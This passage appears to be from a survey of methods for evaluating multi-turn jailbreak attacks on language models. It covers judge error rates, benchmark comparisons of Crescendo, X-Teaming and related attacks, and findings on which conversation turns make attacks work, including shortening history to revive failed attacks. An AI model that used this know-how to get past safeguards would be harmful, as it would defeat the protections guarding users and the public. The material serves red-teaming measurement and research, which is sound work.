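A yes-or-no judge decides whether the reply achieves the target behaviour. It can be a classifier trained for the purpose, such as the one published with HarmBench, or a general chat model given written instructions. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, uses a slightly different criterion, whether the content is unsafe.

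Graded judges give a score, often from 1 to 5, and the tester chooses the lowest score that counts as a success. StrongREJECT, published in 2024, scores how harmful a reply is. It found that many well-known jailbreaks were "empty", meaning that the model stopped refusing but said little that was useful.

A judge's verdict also depends on how the behaviour is described to it. When Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier score identical replies with different descriptions of the behaviour, the measured success rate changed. If the judge of the sauce attack is told only that the customer wanted "a card for home cooks", it may classify a card that contains the whole recipe as harmless.

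### How well judges agree with people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four judges against 596 replies that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people also labelled as successes. Recall is the share of successes labelled by people that the judge also reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
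| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

These figures imply that people labelled about 45% of the replies harmful, while the HarmBench classifier would have labelled 53% harmful and the smallest chat model 3%. The chat models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the results are a warning about judges like these more than about all judges.

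Larger models can be much better judges. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two experts label 700 replies. The experts agreed on 93.4% of them, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Doubao agreed with individual experts on 88.5% to 97.1%. For multi-turn attacks, *ATTCK-R* compared three models' judgments with two doctoral students' labels on 300 conversation samples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 86% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while GPT-4o mini scored 66% and Qwen3 8B 62%.

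The most pessimistic results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran single-message attacks on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels of the replies. By their counts, people labeled 5,205 replies (78%) harmless, although the paper's text gives 78% as the harmful share. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

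The title exaggerates, because the labelled sample included only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful and left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But an attack success rate counts flagged replies as successes, and in this experiment most of them were false positives.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that on some behaviours, judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but consistently disagreed with people.

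Human labels depend on what the labellers want to measure. Schwinn and colleagues counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because they were labelling the model's willingness to comply. A team measuring practical danger would label the same reply differently, and would therefore find a different judge accurate.

### How errors distort a comparison

If every judge made the same mistakes on every attack and target model, rankings might survive. In practice the mistakes vary. Let A be the true success rate of an attack that gets one reply per behaviour, h the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

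reported ASR = h × A + f × (1 − A)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two target models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, so the models seem to differ in safety although only the judge's errors differ. This happens if, for instance, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second.

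In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues scored the same replies with both Llama Guard and a small GPT model, which the paper calls GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-4.1 mini in another. They also compared a sample of the verdicts with human verdicts.

| Target model | ASR, Llama Guard | ASR, GPT judge | Llama Guard agrees with people | GPT judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77% | 13% |
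| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79% | 91% |

Llama Guard rates the DeepSeek model the least safe of the five, while the GPT judge rates it the safest by a wide margin. Human labels support Llama Guard on this model, but its 77% agreement with them overstates how well it distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. It also flagged 60% of the harmless replies, and it scored well mainly because most of the replies were harmful.

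The choice of judge also affects comparisons between test sets. The paper's abstract reports that MultiBreak's success rate on the DeepSeek model is 54 percentage points higher than the next best set's. That lead was measured with Llama Guard as the judge, and it shrinks to three points with the GPT judge. With two newer judges, an older set had a higher success rate than MultiBreak in four of ten combinations of judge and target model.

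Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. This removes the expected false alarms only if the precision was measured on similar data, since precision falls when real successes are rare. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless replies. If the true success rate against a robust model were 5%, the classifier would report about 20%. Multiplying that by the published precision of 83.5% gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. Solving the formula above for A gives the right answer if h and f are known for that model and attack.

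The same formula casts doubt on a margin of error in *ATTCK-R*. The paper estimates that its judge counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones, and it puts the resulting error at about 2.5 percentage points. With those error rates, the average error is that small only if the true success rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 80%, the judge would report about 70% on average.

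Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. An attacker who collects 50 harmless replies per behaviour has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm for each behaviour, and could report a 64% success rate with no real successes. Real errors are less independent, but Schwinn and colleagues found that false alarms inflated the success rate of Best-of-N jailbreaking in the same way. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they compared and the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

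A low success rate can be misleading even when the judge is right. In tests of single-message attacks on 11 models, Hong and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a harmful answer to a plainly worded request but not to the version an attack had rewritten. This happened for 20.3% of prompts on the models they ran themselves and 4.2% on commercial ones. Sometimes the model couldn't understand the rewritten request.

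### MT-JailBench: the same limits for every attack

Zhang and colleagues released MT-JailBench in May 2026 to compare multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions. The framework divides every attack into five modules:

- The attack strategy sets the general approach.
- Message generation turns the strategy into messages.
- The evaluation function judges the replies.
- Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
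- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

Because the modules have standard connections, a tester can replace one and keep the rest.

The researchers tested five attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Of these models, only GPT-5 was released after 2024. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the messages for every attack, and each conversation was limited to five turns.

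They first varied the budget, measured in interactions. An interaction is one message to the target model, the model's reply, and the score. The large budget allowed 50 interactions and let some attacks try several plans. The small budget allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

Then they varied the judge. Each attack normally uses its own, so they took yes-or-no instructions from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door and a five-point scale from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which they also used for Crescendo. In the stricter comparison, an attack succeeded only if all three judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-4o:

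| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | All three judges, 50 interactions | All three judges, 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

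Crescendo rises from fourth place in the first column to first place in the last. Foot-in-the-Door falls from third to last.

The smaller budget more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate because the attack now had one starting point instead of five. Crescendo did slightly better with the smaller budget, but the difference is eight behaviours and may be chance. The larger budget had given Crescendo more retries per turn but no fresh starts, whereas X-Teaming could try ten plans. Crescendo's original experiment used ten separate runs per behaviour. The comparison shows that additional retries don't help Crescendo, but not how much additional runs would.

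Attacks with the same number of interactions may send different numbers of queries. Chain of Attack sends a second copy of each message in an empty chat. If the framework doesn't count these copies, ten interactions could mean twenty queries.

Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% entirely because of differences between the judges. In the small-budget test, a judge using Chain of Attack's instructions accepted fewer than half as many of Foot-in-the-Door's successes as a judge using Foot-in-the-Door's own instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may become too well fitted to it.

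The stricter rule also favours some attacks. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker used the five-point scale, generally the strictest of the three, during their attacks. If a run ends as soon as its own judge reports success, Foot-in-the-Door may have stopped at a weak reply when it could have obtained a stronger one. The five-turn limit also puts it at a disadvantage, since its main published experiment used twelve escalating messages. All three sets of judge instructions ran on GPT-4o without human labels to check them, so the judges could share the same mistakes.

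With both controls in place, the results for all four target models were:

| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |

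With ten interactions, Crescendo leads on three models and X-Teaming leads on GPT-5 by eleven behaviours. The researchers conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently despite its simple design. This conclusion holds for ten interactions, but when the attacker has 50 and all three judges must agree, X-Teaming leads on all four models, with a success rate of 37.7% against Crescendo's 19.0% on GPT-5. Crescendo is therefore the better choice for testers limited to few interactions, and X-Teaming for those who can run more.

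Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of an attack matter most by replacing Crescendo's modules, one at a time, with those of the other attacks. Changing the message generator had the largest effect, and every replacement lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, generate each message based on the previous replies, while the other three prepare their messages in advance.

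This part of the study used only GPT-4o as the target, with up to 20 interactions. The researchers had to simplify some modules to make them interchangeable. Foot-in-the-Door lost one of its two ways of repairing a failure, and Chain of Attack could retry a message but no longer backtrack. Because these changes removed some of what flow control does, the finding that flow control plays a small role is less certain than the finding about message generation. The researchers later tested a recombined attack on 21 models, and its success suggests that the ranking of modules wasn't specific to GPT-4o.

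### The same attack at 74% and 7%

MT-JailBench reports that Crescendo succeeds on 74.2% of HarmBench behaviours with GPT-4o. In the R3 paper, Novikova and colleagues report 6.7% for the same attack, test set and target model, even after five runs per behaviour. The two experiments differed in almost everything else:

| | MT-JailBench | R3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 159 | 90, with 15 from each of six categories |
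| Attacker model | Qwen2.5 32B | Mistral Large, from February 2024 |
| Attacker's instructions | Crescendo's approach, with sample conversations | Newly written, without sample conversations |
| Judge | GPT-4o with a five-point scale | CompassJudge-32B |
| Runs per behaviour | One | Five |
| Limits per run | Five turns, 50 interactions | Ten turns, 20 queries |
| Retries | Up to ten per turn | Up to ten per run |

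The query budget can't explain the gap between Crescendo's results in the R3 experiment and in MT-JailBench. The R3 experiment allowed 100 queries over five runs, while Crescendo reached 79.3% in MT-JailBench with only ten interactions. A weak attacker model doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Crescendo did better in the R3 experiment with the smaller Mistral model (12.2%) than with the larger one.

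GOAT and ActorAttack also scored low there, at no more than 15.6% on GPT-4o, so part of the cause is probably something all the attacks shared. It could be the judge, the selection of behaviours, or the limit of 512 tokens on the target model's replies, which would cut off long answers. But R3 itself reached 42.2% under the same judge and limit, so high success rates were possible. This makes the new instructions for Crescendo another plausible cause.

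Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The easiest first step would be for each team to score the other's saved conversations with its own judge, which would need no new attacks. Until then, neither figure can be taken as Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o.

### What a report must state

Novikova and colleagues ask for multi-turn studies to specify their query budgets, rules for backtracking and judges. Hong and colleagues go further and treat every result as belonging to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, test sample and judge, including the settings of each. For a multi-turn attack, a usable report needs at least the following:

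- **Target model:** the exact version and test date, the system prompt, any filters, the randomness setting and the maximum length of a reply.
- **Behaviours:** which ones the researchers used, how they chose them, and how many the target model performs when asked plainly.
- **Attacker:** the model, its instructions, and every change from the published method.
- **Budget:** the limits on turns, runs and queries, and the average number of queries with failed attempts included. Deleted turns, rehearsals and training queries belong in the count.
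- **Repetition:** the value of k, and preferably the number of successful runs for each behaviour, from which readers can estimate the success rate for smaller values of k.
- **Judge:** its model, instructions and threshold, how much of the conversation it read, and its error rates against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for these errors separately for each target model and attack.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error that reflects the number of behaviours.
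- **Baseline:** the success rate of simply repeating the plain request with the same budget. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each with highly random replies, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% under a slightly different judge.

In the restaurant example, a 60% success rate would be useless without details of how it was measured. A usable report might describe a customer program that tried to extract each of 50 recipes in three runs of at most ten queries each, counting deleted turns. The program obtained 30 recipes (60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points), while asking outright 30 times for each recipe obtained four. The judge compared the whole conversation with the recipe, and two cooks who checked 40 of its verdicts disagreed with three.

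## Whether the conversation itself makes the difference

An attacker who holds a ten-turn conversation puts their messages in a certain order, fills the target model's history with text, and gets ten chances at a harmful reply. Any of these differences could explain why multi-turn attacks often succeed where a single request fails.

### Three explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
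|---|---|---|
| Order | The same messages work less well in another order | Shuffle the messages but keep their number the same |
| Length | Any conversation of the same length works about as well | Replace the early messages with ones that don't lead towards the goal |
| More tries | The same number of separate requests works about as well | Send each request in a new chat, with the same query budget |

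If the order of the questions matters, the customer who wants the sauce recipe should do better by asking about allergies before quantities. If the length of the conversation matters, nine questions about opening hours would prepare the chatbot just as well. If the number of tries matters, the customer could instead ask for the recipe in ten new chats. More than one explanation can be true, and their relative importance may differ between target models.

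Li and colleagues call the first two the organisation and accumulation hypotheses. They count extra queries as part of accumulation, so their experiments don't fully separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of extra queries.

### Why most published results can't settle it

Studies usually compare attacks that take one turn with attacks that take several. *AutoAdv* reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the difference to gradual steering. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but the comparison can't rule out that most of the increase came from extra tries.

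Some attacks clearly depend heavily on how many interactions they are allowed. When Zhang and colleagues cut the budget from 50 interactions to ten, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points on each of four target models. The success rate of X-Teaming, which can restart with a new plan, fell by 16 to 31 points, while Crescendo's changed by five at most.

Many "multi-turn" successes also happen on the first message, before order or length can have any effect. *PsychJail* (2026) trains an attacker to use psychological persuasion, with a reward that favours early success. Its successful attacks took an average of between 1.20 and 1.37 turns on each of the four target models. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a much smaller test on newer models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of five conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one, each time in the first round. Only one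 success in the test came from changing the approach after a refusal.

Comparing long conversations with short ones also doesn't show whether the conversation itself makes the difference, because attackers stop when they succeed. In a set of Crescendo attacks in *PsychoPass* (2026), every failed run lasted the full eight turns, while successful runs averaged 3.3. Longer runs therefore failed more often, but this isn't evidence that long conversations make a model safer.

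*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) directly compared searching over conversations with searching over single messages. Which method did better depended on the task and the target model, but the later turns always revealed some additional failures.

### Escalation against repetition

Li and colleagues compared three ways of trying to elicit the same 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. The first was to ask directly. The second was to repeat the request in the same chat up to ten times, rewording it slightly after each refusal. The third was Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates from harmless questions, over at most ten turns.

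The last column below is calculated from the direct rate and is not a result from the experiment. It gives the highest rate that ten independent requests in new chats could be expected to reach, which would happen only if all the behaviours were equally hard.

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation | Ten new chats, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
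| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating a request gained only 2 to 6 points over asking once, while escalating gained 39 to 62. This is good evidence against the idea that any long exchange weakens a model's refusals.

This is weaker evidence against the third explanation because the repeated requests all took place in one chat, where the target model could read its own earlier refusals and may have continued the pattern. Making each of the ten requests in a new chat would avoid this problem. On GPT-4o, those requests might succeed on between 12% of behaviours, if the same ones always worked, and 72%, which is as high as the success rate for escalation. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

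The escalating attack, Foot-in-the-Door, could also delete a refused message and try an easier step, which the persistent attacker couldn't do. Li and colleagues don't specify whether deleted messages counted towards the ten turns, so escalation may have used more queries. Its lead therefore reflects the order of its messages, its ability to replace refused ones, and possibly the extra queries.

Foot-in-the-Door's results depend on the judge more than any other attack's do. GPT-4o judged every condition on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison fairer, but the judge may still make more errors in some conditions than in others. The persistent attacker always asks for the forbidden behaviour itself, while an escalating attacker also asks for milder versions, and a lenient judge may count an answer to one of those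 as a success.

When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its successes on GPT-5 as well as on GPT-4o, with its success rate falling from 71.1% to 12.0%. Repetition would probably also succeed less often under stricter judging, so escalation may well keep a lead over it, but nobody has measured how large.

### The same number of messages in a different order

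A second experiment by Li and colleagues better isolates the effect of question order. They used an attack called MRCJ, in which the attacker asks a series of preparatory questions with known levels of harmfulness before making the forbidden request. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed at a low level of harmfulness, or came in random order, with the same number of turns in each case. The experiment used 50 forbidden requests and seven target models, all from 2024 or earlier.

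Questions in rising order succeeded 89% of the time on average, constant low-level questions 77%, and questions in random order 60%. Li and colleagues write that rising order was best on all seven models, but their table shows that constant low-level questions did equally well on two versions of Vicuna, and random order did equally well on Mistral.

The gap between rising and random order is the clearest evidence that order matters, because both used questions from the same range of harmfulness. However, questions of low harmfulness did better on average than the random mixture, without any escalation. Part of the benefit of a rising order may simply be that it avoids early questions that make the target model more likely to refuse.

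### The effective horizon

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, started from attacks that had already worked and tested how much of each conversation they could throw away. They deleted the earliest attacker messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that brings back the original score:

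H = smallest k for which ṽ_k ≥ v_j − ε

Here v_j is the score at turn j of the original attack, ṽ_k is the score after replaying only the last k messages up to that turn, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers accept. Dividing H by j gives the share of the messages that was enough to keep the drop within ε.

Suppose the customer got the recipe in four messages, which asked in turn about allergies, the smoky taste, a shopping list and the quantities. In a new chat, asking only about the quantities fails, but asking for the shopping list and then the quantities scores 4 again. The effective horizon is therefore two of the four messages, a ratio of 0.5.

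*M2S* (2025) instead rewrites a multi-turn attack as one new prompt. Such a prompt can contain information from the whole conversation, so its success doesn't show which of the original messages mattered.

Wei and colleagues replayed attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B and by the trained attacker TROJail on Llama 3.1 8B. Both attackers had up to five turns for each of 200 behaviours. GPT-4o scored the X-Teaming attacks, and only the top score of 5 counted as a success. The HarmBench classifier judged the TROJail attacks.

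For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. With two turns, the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. For longer attacks, the average was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6.

Few X-Teaming attacks in this sample succeeded on exactly the fifth turn, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,500 behaviours. This gave 111 five-turn successes with an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five. Attacks that failed after a promising start showed the same pattern. Among those that peaked at a score of 4, the ratio was 0.73 for peaks at the second turn and 0.53 for peaks at the fifth.

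### Restarting failed attacks with less history

If the early messages aren't needed, an attacker whose conversation has stalled might do better without them. Wei and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Attacks that failed after five turns got up to five more under one of three conditions. The attacker either continued from the end, returned to the highest-scoring turn with all the history before it, or returned to that turn with only as many of the most recent messages as were needed to reproduce its score.

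These are the final success rates for X-Teaming:

| Target model | After first five turns | Continue from the end | Best turn, full history | Best turn, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
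| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.1% | 33.9% |

The shortened history was best on every model, with an average gain of 17.4 percentage points over the first five turns. Going back with the full history gained 10.5 points, and continuing gained 8.8. With ActorBreaker, the shortened history gained 19.2 points, and the other two methods each gained 14.2.

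These results are hard to reconcile with the length explanation, which predicts that removing text makes the target model more resistant. The extra replays don't explain X-Teaming's improvement, because even with them included, the shortened version averaged 16.3 queries per behaviour, slightly fewer than the other two. For ActorBreaker, the shortened version averaged 8.6 queries instead of 6.1, so extra tries could explain some of that gain.

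The two versions that return to the best turn differ in two ways, although Wei and colleagues write that they differ only in how much history they keep. The shortened version also continues from newly written replies, and only if the replay scored at least as high as the original. Some of its gain may therefore come from selecting good replies. Replaying the full history under the same rule would show how much comes from shortening it.

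### Giving earlier messages less credit

The researchers also changed how TROJail assigns credit for the final outcome during learning. The new version gives full credit to messages inside the effective horizon and only a fraction β of it to earlier ones, instead of sharing it equally.

They trained attackers against three small models and tested each on three sets of behaviours, with three attempts per behaviour. Setting β to zero improved five of the nine results and worsened four. They then tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, chose the best value for each target model on HarmBench, and used the same attacker on the other two sets. All nine results improved, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

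The choice of β accounts for nearly all of this. The success rate averaged 87.2% across all three values, compared with 86.8% for the original training. On Gemma 2, every value raised the success rate. On Llama 3.1, a β of 0.1 raised the HarmBench result from 85.8% to 95.3%, while 0.3 lowered it to 77.5%. On Qwen2.5, 0.3 did better than 0.1.

Such irregular results may reflect luck in training. The published error margins cover variation between repeated tests of an attacker, but not between repeated training runs. Testing on two further sets doesn't rule out luck, since an attacker that happened to train well would probably do well on all three. The experiment shows that reduced credit can produce strong attackers, but not yet that it does so reliably.

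Wei and colleagues ran a related experiment on TurnGate, a defence that decides at every turn whether to let a conversation continue or block it. Its training normally takes account of what happens in all later turns, but they also trained versions that considered only a few later turns, or none. After they chose a suitable blocking threshold for each version, the scores ranged only from 0.659 to 0.664 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence still read the whole conversation before every decision, so this result does not justify letting a safeguard ignore earlier turns.

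### How far to trust the replays

An attacker may have needed a message to find an attack even if a replay works without it. The customer may have thought of the shopping list only because the chatbot mentioned paprika two turns before. Wei and colleagues state this limitation repeatedly and give earlier messages some credit because of it. The effective horizon measures what is needed to repeat an attack and excludes the effort of finding it.

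The second problem is that a language model's replies vary by chance. The method tries several endings and reports the shortest one that works, so one lucky reply to a short ending is enough to lower the result. Suppose an attack reliably works with all five messages, while each shorter ending has a one-in-three chance of reaching the same score. With one replay per ending, the shortest success would average 2.6 messages, a ratio of 0.52, which is almost exactly what Wei and colleagues found.

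They suggest repeated replays as future work but don't discuss this bias. They also leave the horizon undefined when no ending reproduces the score, and they don't report how often that happened. A better measure would replay the complete conversation and each shorter ending many times, then find the shortest ending that works about as often as the complete conversation.

The method can also overstate how many messages matter. It deletes messages only from the beginning, so if an early message is essential, every later message is counted too. If the chatbot helps because the customer began by saying they were a home cook, the horizon covers the whole conversation, even if the third message was an irrelevant question about opening hours.

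The removal test in TRACE, by He and colleagues, avoids that problem. It found that nearly half of the turns before the last were necessary, so a five-turn attack would need about three of its messages, including the last. Chance biases this test in the opposite direction, because an unlucky refusal makes a useless turn look necessary. The two methods used different attackers, but they give similar answers despite their opposite biases, which is reassuring. The true share may not be exactly half, but many successful conversations probably contain messages that the result doesn't depend on.

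### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies are evidence against conversation length as the main explanation. Li and colleagues gained little by adding turns without a plan, and Wei and colleagues could often remove turns without weakening the attack.

Li and colleagues attribute success to a gradual build-up from harmless questions, whereas in the replays the part that can be removed is usually the opening. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if only the last few steps of the build-up matter. For example, a customer may need to ask for a shopping list before asking for quantities, without having to ask about allergies first. Foot-in-the-Door likewise depended more on its later messages than on its early ones.

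The studies also used different attacks. X-Teaming and TROJail can change approach mid-conversation, so their early turns may include failed attempts that a planned escalation wouldn't contain. Replaying shortened Foot-in-the-Door conversations and shuffling X-Teaming's messages would show whether each result holds for the other kind of attack.

Neither study rules out the third explanation. If a two-message ending works one time in three, an attacker who knows that ending can try it in a few new chats and skip the longer conversation. Testing this would require giving direct requests, short endings and full conversations the same total number of queries, with a new chat for every attempt and the same judge throughout.

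## What multi-turn tests show about current models and their defences

Researchers first tested most multi-turn attacks on models from 2024 or earlier. Three studies from 2026 tried them on newer models, with different budgets and judges.

### The recombined attack on 21 models

Zhang and colleagues used MT-JailBench, their framework for running attacks under equal conditions, to combine the two strongest attacks they had tested. The combination, CrescendoX, writes each message the way Crescendo does but uses X-Teaming's rules for rewriting a failed message and for deciding whether to continue, retry or start again.

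The researchers ran CrescendoX and both original attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with a fixed budget and a judge that scored on a five-point scale. The budget was probably small, because X-Teaming succeeded on 33% of behaviours against GPT-5, and in the earlier comparison it had reached 32% with ten interactions and 57% with 50.

| Target model | Weights | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
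|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Open | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 89.9% | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 88.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | Open | 88.7% | 74.2% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | 88.7% | 65.4% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 86.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Open | 83.6% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
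| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 82.4% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open | 78.6% | 48.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 77.4% | 63.5% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 73.4% | 58.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 71.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Closed | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 56.0% | 42.1% | 37.7% |
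| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Closed | 52.2% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

CrescendoX beat both originals on every model except the two from Anthropic, where Crescendo elicited ten more behaviours than CrescendoX from Sonnet and five more from Haiku. Crescendo elicited 49 behaviours from Sonnet, while X-Teaming elicited only five from Sonnet and one from Haiku. A tester who had used only X-Teaming would have thought both models almost immune.

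On average, CrescendoX succeeded on 81% of behaviours against the twelve open-weight models and 57% against the nine closed ones. Results varied widely among the closed models, and newer models aren't reliably safer. CrescendoX succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, than against the small Llama 3 8B, from April 2024.

### Newer targets and a second attempt

Wei and colleagues' October 2026 study of how much of a conversation an attack needs included several models released after those in the table above. The table below shows how X-Teaming and ActorBreaker did on the same 159 behaviours after five turns. The last column shows ActorBreaker's final success rate when failed attacks got up to five more turns, starting from their best turn with a shortened history.

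| Target model | X-Teaming, five turns | ActorBreaker, five turns | ActorBreaker, after five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 32.7% | 60.4% |

Attack success rates from two studies are hard to compare, because a change of judge alone can shift them by tens of percentage points. But X-Teaming succeeded against Qwen3 30B on a similar share of behaviours in both studies, 62% and 68%, so a stricter judge is unlikely to be the only reason for the low rates on the newest models.

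They do depend on when the attacker gives up. The second attempt tripled ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

News reports in July 2026 said that researchers at the networking company Cisco had got past chatbots' safeguards against questions about biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal, they did this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article gave success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models.

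Those percentages match the results for 15 models from the same five companies in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report published for Cisco in May. The results cover many kinds of harm, and the report has no separate rate for biological weapons. The article's headline is therefore misleading, because it puts the 88% next to "bioweapon queries".

Each model in the May report received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. The attacks used five main strategies, including Crescendo, role-play and reframing a request after a refusal. Conley and Chang aimed to measure the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process and describe neither its judge nor a limit on turns. These are some of their results:

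| Target model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The two tests sorted harms into different categories, and Cisco had chosen many of the single prompts because they often work, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure how much a conversation adds. That includes the gap for GPT-5.4, which Conley and Chang call a ninefold increase. The results do show that models can rank very differently on single prompts and in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did poorly on the single-prompt test but best of all 15 models on the multi-turn test.

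Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. A test result for this model means little unless the tester reports whether reasoning was on.

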